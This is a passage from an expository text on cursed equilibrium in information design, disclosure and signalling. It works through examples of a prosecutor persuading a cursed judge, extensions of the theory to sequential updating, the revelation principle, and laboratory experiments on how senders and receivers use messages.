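| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 13 | 87 |
| 5/7 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 100 |
| Above 5/7 | Out of reach | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Up to a point, the judge's mistake protects her. She demands better evidence than she needs, so the prosecutor has to provide it, and the number of just verdicts rises from 70 to 100. She doesn't notice the improvement, because after every incriminating message she still thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely. Once her degree of cursedness exceeds 5/7, the benefit disappears, because she acquits everyone and is right only about the 70 who are innocent.

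The prosecutor may not know how cursed the judge is. Suppose half the judges are Bayesian and the other half have χ = 1/2. Each message then has to recommend a plan, as it did for lenient and strict judges, and the prosecutor can still merge messages that lead to the same plan. An investigation aimed only at the Bayesians would get 30 convictions per 100 defendants, while one that also persuades the cursed judges would get 43.

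### Silence and degrees

When a sender hasn't committed to a rule, the receiver's cursedness also changes what the sender wants to say. If all claims are verifiable, a Bayesian receiver assumes silence hides the worst news, so the sender gains nothing by withholding results. Eyster and Rabin point out that a cursed receiver may think good types also stay silent, so types with moderately bad news can gain by withholding it.

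A small calculation, which is not from the literature, shows how much they may withhold. Suppose a candidate's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the candidate can prove it or say nothing, and voters accept proof at face value. If candidates below some level $c$ stay silent, the correct estimate of a silent candidate's quality is $c/2$, but cursed voters estimate

$$\chi\cdot\tfrac12+(1-\chi)\cdot\tfrac{c}{2}.$$

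The candidate at the cutoff quality $c$ must be indifferent between proof and silence, so this estimate of a silent candidate's quality has to equal $c$, which gives $c=\chi/(1+\chi)$. With Bayesian voters ($\chi=0$), every candidate except the worst discloses. With $\chi=1/2$, the lowest third stay silent, and voters think their average quality is one third when it is actually one sixth.

In job-market signalling, cursed employers make it cheaper for workers to reveal their types. Suppose half the workers produce 50 and half produce 100, and an employer pays what it expects a worker to produce. If education separates the two types and the employer is Bayesian, a degree raises the wage by 50, so it must cost the less productive type at least 50 to keep that type from getting one. If χ is 0.4, the employer pays 90 to workers with a degree and 60 to the others, so a degree that costs the less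 productive type 30 is enough. Lin and Tan prove that for every χ below 1 there are equilibria in which the two types get different amounts of education, and that the education levels in these equilibria fall as χ rises. Two messages are therefore still enough to reveal the two types. When χ is 1, the employer ignores education, so nobody gets any.

### A second message

With χ of 0.8, no single message leads to a conviction, since even proof of guilt raises the judge's belief only to $0.8\times0.3+0.2\times1=0.44$. Suppose the prosecutor then sends a second message that also reveals the truth. If the judge updates again in the same way, starting from 0.44, her belief rises to

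$$0.8\times0.44+0.2\times1=0.552,$$

and she convicts. With two rounds of messages, the prosecutor gets all 30 guilty defendants convicted. If he replaced the two messages with one recommendation to convict, he would get no convictions at all. One message per action is therefore no longer enough when messages can arrive in stages.

Azrieli and Das found similar gains with conservative receivers, who are assumed to distort each update separately. Whether a cursed receiver does the same depends on how one extends Eyster and Rabin's theory to events that unfold over time. In their version, players choose a plan for the whole game at the start. The prosecutor's two messages then count as one action, and the judge's belief after both is 0.44.

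Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, instead have players update after every stage. If $h$ is the list of messages so far and $\mu_{t-1}$ the belief they left behind, the belief after the next message $m_t$ is

$$\mu_t(\omega)=\chi\,\mu_{t-1}(\omega)+(1-\chi)\,\frac{\mu_{t-1}(\omega)\,\pi(m_t\mid h,\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\mu_{t-1}(\omega')\,\pi(m_t\mid h,\omega')}.$$

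The first message gives 0.44, as before. Whether the second gives 0.552 depends on the prosecutor's rule, because the fraction in the formula depends on how likely an innocent defendant would be to get a second "guilty" after a first one. When the first message reveals the truth, no innocent defendant gets a first "guilty", so a Bayesian judge would never need this probability. But the cursed judge still gives innocence a probability of 0.56, so her conclusion depends on what the rule prescribes for this impossible case.

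Suppose the second message comes from a fresh investigation, which would clear an innocent defendant whatever the first message was. The fraction is then 1, and the judge's belief rises to 0.552, so she convicts. Suppose instead that the rule is to read out the first message again. An innocent defendant with a first "guilty" would then be certain to get a second, so the judge learns nothing new from the repetition. The fraction is 0.44, her belief stays at 0.44, and she acquits. The same defendants get the same messages under both rules, which differ only in how they would treat an innocent defendant with a first "guilty", a case that never arises. If such a defendant would get a second "guilty" with probability $z$, the judge convicts only if $z$ is at most about 0.28.

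If the defendant is guilty and every message comes from a fresh investigation that reveals the truth, the judge's belief that he is guilty after $n$ messages is $1-0.7\chi^n$. She needs two messages to convict when χ is 0.8, four when it is 0.9 and seven when it is 0.95. The number she needs is finite for any χ below 1, but it grows without bound as χ approaches 1.

Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, give an example with a broadcaster who earns a reward for every truthful announcement and so always tells the truth. The state is equally likely to be good or bad. The broadcaster announces the state twice, and after each announcement a different person decides whether to invest. Suppose investing gains 0.5 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, and χ is 0.75. After the first "good", the belief in the good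 state is 0.625, which is too low for the first person to invest. After the second, it is about 0.72, and the second person invests. The first person also thinks the broadcaster will announce "good" again with probability 0.625, although the broadcaster is certain to do so.

### Receivers who learn from what they see

In *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, Cohen and Li (2022) extend the theory in a different direction. Their players overlook the information in events they can only imagine, but draw correct conclusions from events they observe. Cohen and Li illustrate the difference with a trading game from Eyster and Rabin, in which three states are equally likely.

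| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's gain from trade | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Player 2's gain from trade | −3 | −1 | 3 |

Player 1 knows only whether the state is 3, and player 2 knows only whether it is 1. Trade requires both to accept. Player 1 accepts in states 1 and 2 and declines in state 3. If a Bayesian player 2 knows that the state is 2 or 3, she realises that player 1 would accept only in state 2, so she declines.

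If the two players decide at the same time, a fully cursed player 2 thinks that player 1 accepts half of the time in either state. Player 2 therefore expects trade to be equally likely to lose 1 or gain 3, and accepts. Trade takes place in state 2, and player 2 loses. If player 2 instead sees player 1 accept before deciding, nothing changes in Eyster and Rabin's theory, because the players have the same complete plans to choose from. In Fong and colleagues' theory, player 2 still accepts if χ is at least one half. In Cohen and Li's theory, player 2 infers that the state is 2 and declines. Eyster and Rabin thought that people would be less cursed about actions they had observed.

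The judge reads the message before she decides. Comparing the two theories, Fong and colleagues prove that a player in Cohen and Li's theory always holds the correct posterior about the others' types, however cursed the player is. The judge is therefore not misled, and the prosecutor gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants, as in the original example. A second truthful message adds nothing to the first.

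The judge's mistake would return if, before reading the message, she had to fill in a form giving a verdict for each possible message. Cohen and Li's theory coincides with Eyster and Rabin's when two players act at the same time, so a fully cursed judge would treat guilt as 30 percent likely whatever the message. She would enter "acquit" every time, even though she would convict if she read the message first.

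In Cohen and Li's theory, the sender can be the one who makes the mistake. Fong and colleagues describe a game in which a sender of either type chooses between messages A and B, and the receiver then goes left or right. Sending A gets the sender 2 if the receiver goes left and −1 if the receiver goes right. Sending B gets the sender 4 if the receiver goes left and 1 if the receiver goes right. The receiver always goes right after B, so if the receiver would go left after A, both types should send A and get 2 instead of 1. But a cursed sender may put some weight on the receiver going right whatever the message is. If that weight is at least one third, there is an equilibrium in which both types send B.

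That equilibrium disappears if the receiver's options have different names after B than after A, because the sender can then no longer treat the two choices as the same. In Fong and colleagues' own theory, the names make no difference.

### Cursed players in a mechanism

The altered payoffs also help to answer whether the revelation principle holds for cursed players. Consider a mechanism in which everyone sends a message at the same time and a rule turns the messages into an outcome $x$. By Eyster and Rabin's rearrangement, a cursed player $i$ of type $\theta_i$ acts like a Bayesian player with the payoff

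$$u_i^\chi(x,\theta)=(1-\chi)\,u_i(x,\theta)+\chi\sum_{\theta'_{-i}}p(\theta'_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,u_i(x,\theta_i,\theta'_{-i}).$$

This payoff depends on the outcome and the types, but not on the messages or the rule that connects them to outcomes. Cursed players therefore play any such mechanism as Bayesian players with these payoffs would, and the payoffs stay the same when the designer changes the mechanism. The simulation proof applies unchanged, so for every cursed equilibrium there is a direct mechanism with the same outcomes in which honesty is a cursed equilibrium.

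Rubbini (2024), in *The Revelation Principle without Rational Expectations*, derives this result in a different way. He shows that the revelation principle holds for any theory of behaviour that meets three conditions. Renaming the messages must not change what people do, giving a player duplicates of a message must not destroy an equilibrium, and removing messages that nobody sends must not destroy one either. Cursed equilibrium meets all three. Rubbini regards the last condition as the most restrictive.

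The condition about unused messages fails in some versions of *level-k* theory, in which players reason a fixed number of steps from a simple starting guess about what others will do. That guess may include messages that nobody sends, and removing them changes everybody's reasoning. Crawford (2015) found that the revelation principle fails for level-k traders. Dasgupta and colleagues had foreseen this problem for players with beliefs directly about messages. A cursed player's beliefs, however, carry over to a new mechanism because they depend on how often the others actually take each action.

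In the car example, a buyer with χ of 0.8 acts like a Bayesian who values a lemon at $1,200 and a good car at $1,800. In the direct mechanism, the owner reports which kind of car it is, and a car reported to be a lemon sells for $1,000. According to the theorem, the buyer agrees to this as readily as to the original trade, because the buyer still gives a reported lemon a 40 percent chance of being good. It is hard to imagine a buyer signing such a contract. The theorem is correct for a fixed χ, but when people state their private information outright, its connection with the outcome may be easier to see. If χ falls as a result, the direct mechanism no longer reproduces the old outcome.

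This concern doesn't arise when each player's payoff depends only on the outcome and the player's own type, and the others' types carry no further information about it. Averaging over the others' types then leaves $u_i^\chi$ equal to $u_i$. Eyster and Rabin prove that cursed and Bayesian equilibria coincide in such games. In the painting auction from the section on Myerson, where each bidder knew how much they valued the painting, cursed bidders would also bid half their values. Cursedness matters in auctions of drilling rights, for example, where the other bidders' information also bears on what the rights are worth.

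A cursed player can report honestly in a direct mechanism and still do badly, as the buyer of the lemon does. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) looks for auctions in which cursed bidders want to report honestly and nobody pays more than the object is worth to them. Sometimes the auctioneer has to pay bidders to achieve this. If bidders are allowed to overpay, cursed bidders can bring in more revenue than rational ones, as Eyster and Rabin had shown for second-price auctions.

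A designer may also not know who is cursed. Two bidders with the same information but different values of χ may have sent different messages in the old mechanism, so simulating that mechanism requires both the information and χ. A player's type then includes χ, and one message per type means one message for each combination of information and χ. Murooka and Yamashita (2025), in *Optimal Trade Mechanisms with Adverse Selection and Inferential Naïvety*, study a seller whose buyers may be rational or may overlook the link between the seller's offer and the seller's private information. They find the best menu of offers and show that all types of buyers trade under it, however severe the lemons problem is. They also give conditions under which no other mechanism does better than such a menu.

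The argument from altered payoffs covers only mechanisms in which everyone acts at once. The examples of the judge who needs two proofs of guilt and the judge who fills in her form in advance suggest that a designer can lose something by combining several rounds into one, but this is an inference, not a published theorem.

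## Laboratory evidence on message sets and on how receivers read messages

If two messages are enough, a third should make no difference. One experiment tested this with committed senders, and removing the unneeded message brought their behaviour slightly closer to the prediction. In cheap talk, where people have to work out what messages mean, the size of the message set affects which outcome they reach. Receivers also react to the name of a message and not only to what it reveals, which none of the theorems allows for.

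### Learning what messages mean

When nobody announces a rule, people have to settle on a meaning for each message. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, describe a 1998 experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle. In each group, six senders and six receivers played 20 rounds with changing partners. The game had two types, two actions and two messages, A and B, which had no agreed meaning. If the receiver's action suited the sender's type, both got a 70 percent chance of winning a dollar.

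In the first round, pairs succeeded 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The success rate rose to 74 percent by round 10 and 95 percent by round 20, and 11 of the 15 groups communicated perfectly at the end. Everyone could see which messages each type had sent in earlier rounds. Bruner and colleagues didn't show participants this history, and about 80 percent of pairs succeeded after 60 rounds. When they used three types, three messages and three actions, there were enough messages to tell the types apart, but only three of ten sessions reached full separation, in which each type sends its own message.

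In *The Effect of Message Space Size on Learning and Outcomes*, Blume, DeJong and Sprinkle (2008) varied the number of messages, which again had no prior meaning. Senders and receivers who wanted the same thing gradually reached full separation, but when their interests only partly agreed, the result depended on the size of the message set.

| Messages available | What the players did | Learning |
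|---|---|---|
| Two | Some types shared a message, with very little play outside equilibrium | Gradual |
| Three | Full separation was most frequent, but types often shared a message | Gradual and incomplete |
| Four | Full separation was still most frequent, but types shared messages more often than with three, and there was less play outside equilibrium | Gradual and incomplete |

Full separation was impossible with two messages because there were more types than messages. The fourth message was not needed for full separation or partial sharing, but it changed how often each occurred. The theorems for cheap talk characterize the payoffs that some equilibrium can produce with a given number of messages, but they do not predict which equilibrium people will reach.

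Having more symbols than necessary can even help players agree on a code. In an experiment by Selten and Warglien, also covered in the survey by Blume, Lai and Lim, pairs of players had to invent codes for geometric figures, and each letter cost the sender a small amount. The pairs arrived at a common code in 42 percent of cases, and did so more easily when they had more letters to choose from, although two letters would in principle have been enough.

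A message cost can also help people settle on what a message means. In an experiment by De Jaegher, Rosenkranz and Weitzel, one of two states was more likely than the other, and senders could either send a single message or stay silent. When sending the message had a small cost, most play followed the cheapest convention, in which the message stood for the rarer state. This convention was also common when the message was free, but less so.

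### Advice that receivers follow too readily

In a later experiment, Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle compared meaningless messages with recommendations, which were numbers that matched the actions. The game had three types and five actions. Groups of six senders and six receivers played 20 rounds with common interests and then 40 rounds in which their interests partly conflicted. Senders who wanted to distinguish their type from the others did so more clearly when the messages were recommendations.

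But Blume, Lai and Lim report that some receivers kept following recommendations that revealed the sender's type, even when another action was better for them against that type. In one version of the game, the first type got its favourite action every time in the last five rounds, although no equilibrium includes that action. This behaviour doesn't fit the assumption behind straightforward signals, that receivers follow a recommendation because it is in their interest.

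Other cheap-talk experiments had similar results. Cai and Wang studied senders with such a strong incentive to exaggerate that no message should have been informative. Senders were more truthful than predicted and receivers more trusting, though average payoffs were close to the equilibrium prediction. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz let sellers describe the quality of an asset as low, medium or high, or say nothing. In theory these descriptions should not have affected trade, but buyers believed inflated claims and often bid more than the asset was worth.

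A short list of messages might encourage exaggeration that would not occur in ordinary conversation. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) tested this by letting people write free text, and found that the familiar patterns persisted. Free text improved efficiency, and senders benefited more than receivers. The larger number of possible messages may not explain this gain, because free text also differs from a list of numbers in many other ways.

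### Senders who can commit

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested persuasion, disclosure and cheap talk in one design. A computer draws a ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver wins $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender wins $2 if the receiver guesses red. The sender first announces a rule that gives the probability of each message ("red", "blue" or an empty message) for each colour of ball. With probability $\rho$, the message comes from this rule. Otherwise the sender sees the ball and can secretly change the rule.

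With full commitment ($\rho=1$), this is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of one third. The sender does best by announcing "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue, so the receiver guesses red two thirds of the time. With $\rho=0.8$, the sender will always say "red" when free to revise, and so should commit to saying it only three eighths of the time when the ball is blue. The overall probability that a blue ball is announced as "red" is then again $0.8\times\tfrac38+0.2=\tfrac12$.

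In half of the treatments, messages were verifiable, so the sender could only name the true colour or send the empty message. With little commitment, an empty message should reveal that the ball is blue, so receivers learn everything. With full commitment, the sender should send the empty message for the red ball and for half of the blue ones, which leads to the same guesses as the best rule with unverifiable messages. More commitment should therefore make verifiable messages less informative and unverifiable ones more informative.

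The subjects were 384 New York University undergraduates, in six treatments of four sessions each. Each kept the same role for 25 paid rounds and changed partners every round. Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative each sender was by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would have made. The figures come from the last ten rounds.

| | $\rho=0.2$ | $\rho=0.8$ | $\rho=1$ |
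|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Commitment moved behaviour in the predicted directions, but by less than predicted, especially when messages were verifiable. Individual senders also understood the temptation to go back on a rule. With $\rho=0.8$, the correlation fell from 0.43 under the announced rules to 0.02 under the secret revisions when messages were unverifiable, and rose from 0.83 to 0.99 when they were verifiable.

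The largest discrepancy is at full commitment, where verifiable and unverifiable messages should be equally informative but had correlations of 0.77 and 0.34. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to *commitment blindness*, in which senders announce the rule they would follow if they weren't committed to it. With $\rho=0.8$, about 30 percent of senders' rules in the unverifiable treatment were to say "red" whatever the ball, and 33 percent of those in the verifiable treatment were to reveal everything. A dislike of lying can't explain the gap, because it would make unverifiable messages more informative. A statistical model with several kinds of sender and random mistakes reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap. The experiment doesn't show whether these senders misunderstood commitment or misjudged the receivers.

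Senders also adjusted too little when the receiver was harder to persuade. The *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) describes an additional treatment with 72 subjects in which a correct guess of red paid the receiver only 67 cents, so a Bayesian needed a posterior of 0.75 to guess red. Informativeness here is the gap between a Bayesian's average belief in red when the ball is red and when it is blue. In theory it should have risen from 0.25 to 0.63, but it rose from 0.30 to 0.42. The cursed judge's verdicts in the previous section improved only because the prosecutor responded to her reluctance with better evidence. A prosecutor who adjusted as little as these senders would often fail to persuade her.

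Two other persuasion experiments made the sender's task easier. Au and Li let senders choose the posteriors directly, so there were no messages and receivers did not need to apply Bayes' rule. Nguyen gave senders a small set of ready-made rules to choose from, and Fréchette and colleagues report that a large share of senders chose well, given how receivers actually behaved.

### Taking away the spare message

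With unverifiable messages and full commitment, the sender needs only "red" and "blue". The experiment also included an empty message to keep the treatments comparable. In preliminary figures that Fréchette and colleagues presented in 2017, senders still used it for 14 percent of red balls and 17 percent of blue ones.

Another 70 subjects played the same game without the empty message. The supplement compares the two versions.

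| | Three messages | Two messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation (prediction 0.50) | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Rules close to a best reply to actual receivers | 44% | 63.5% |
| Rules that fit no clear pattern | 21.1% | 12.9% |

Receivers responded to "red" in much the same way in both versions, so the shorter list did not hurt the senders, and it seems to have made their task easier.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of having one message per action. The urn game has two states and two actions, so a set of two messages has one per state and also one per action. Receivers can read "red" as a description of the ball or as a recommendation to guess red. The experimenters also removed a message that was not a second way of getting receivers to guess red, so they didn't test what happens when a sender merges two persuasive messages.

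Such a test would compare, for example, two disclosure rules. Under the first, two equally common messages lead to posteriors of 0.9 and 0.6 that the state is red. The second merges them into one message with a posterior of 0.75. A Bayesian receiver would guess red after any of the three messages. But someone who guesses red only when its probability is at least 0.7 would do so more often under the second rule, and someone who requires 0.8 would no longer guess red.

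### What receivers respond to

In the two-message treatment, 46 percent of receivers always behaved as if they had a personal threshold, guessing red when the posterior was above it, and 89 percent did so in more than four fifths of their guesses. Only a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of the threshold that a Bayesian's choices would have implied. Some of the others demanded too much evidence before guessing red, and some demanded too little.

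A sender who doesn't know the receiver's threshold is like the prosecutor facing lenient and strict judges, so one message per action may not reproduce every outcome. With two colours of ball, two messages are still enough for the sender to get the best payoff.

The best rule does change against the receivers in the experiment. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that a sender with full commitment and unverifiable messages would do best with a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. This means saying "red" for about 37 percent of the blue balls instead of half, so that a Bayesian who hears "red" is 57 percent sure the ball is red. The data therefore give some support to De Clippel and Zhang's advice to leave a margin for the receiver's mistakes.

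A harder problem for the theory is that names matter. The supplement gives the share of receivers who guessed red in the two-message treatment.

| Correct posterior for red | After "red" | After "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| At least one half | 62% | 38% |
| Below one half | 21% | 5% |

Part of the difference could arise because "red" messages tended to carry stronger evidence within each row. But in the 2017 figures for the three-message version, which hold the posterior fixed, "blue" still lowered the chance of a red guess by 15 percentage points. A distortion function cannot describe receivers who react to the names of messages.

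Long message lists are still unnecessary if the receiver's response depends only on the posterior and the message's name. Each message then has a fixed value to the sender every time it is used, so Aybas and Turkel's procedure for discarding surplus messages works as it did for costly messages. The sender only has to choose the right two names. In this experiment, a message named after the desired guess was more persuasive, which favours plain recommendations.

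### How cursed are people?

The receivers who demanded too much evidence look like cursed receivers. The calculation used for the cursed judge, with a prior of one third, implies that a cursed receiver guesses red only if the correct posterior is at least 0.56 when χ is 0.25, 0.67 when it is 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.75. But no value of χ gives a threshold below one half, so cursedness can't explain the gullible receivers. In the unverifiable treatment with $\rho=0.2$, the one closest to cheap talk, every receiver whose threshold differed from the Bayesian one was gullible.

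The sceptical receivers' thresholds are not good estimates of χ either. With full commitment, a computer drew the message from a published rule. The message therefore resembles the laboratory result that goes straight to the judge, which even a cursed judge reads correctly. The sceptics' behaviour is better evidence of conservative updating than of cursedness.

The main evidence for cursedness comes from games in which people must draw inferences from an informed person's choices. Eyster and Rabin analysed earlier experiments on auctions, trade, voting and disclosure. Except in one condition of one experiment, every value of the cursedness parameter χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than Bayesian equilibrium did. An extra parameter chosen after seeing the data can never make a model fit worse, but here a wide range of values did better, so the result doesn't depend on picking the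 best one.

The range is not an estimate of how cursed people are, and it is compatible with quite different results for the prosecutor. The prosecutor's best investigation would get between 37.5 and 60 convictions per 100 defendants, depending on where in the range the judge's cursedness fell. The buyer in the used-car example, who agrees to trade only if χ is above two thirds, would refuse at every value in the range.

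The evidence also varies by setting. Bidders in many laboratory auctions paid more on average than the object was worth, as cursed bidders would when there are enough of them. In a disclosure experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, people with moderately bad news stayed silent, as we would expect if their audience doesn't assume the worst. The results of a jury experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey are less clear. A juror's vote matters only when the other votes are closely balanced, and that balance is evidence of what the other jurors know, which a cursed juror underrates. Eyster and Rabin found support for their theory in large juries but no direct support in small ones, though cursed mistakes were more frequent than other mistakes once they controlled for how much each mistake cost.

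These games don't separate the original theory from the version in which players update after every stage. *The Winner's Curse in a Takeover Game with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Tan, 2025) applies that later version, cursed sequential equilibrium, to a buyer and a seller who each know something the other doesn't. In Tan's model, how much information they convey and how efficiently they trade depend on the stakes and on how unequally informed they are. One of Tan's two experiments concerns unequal information, and the other tests whether experience in different roles changes cursed behaviour. In an earlier experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, participants switched between buying and selling every round, but buyers still made the related mistake of believing inflated claims.
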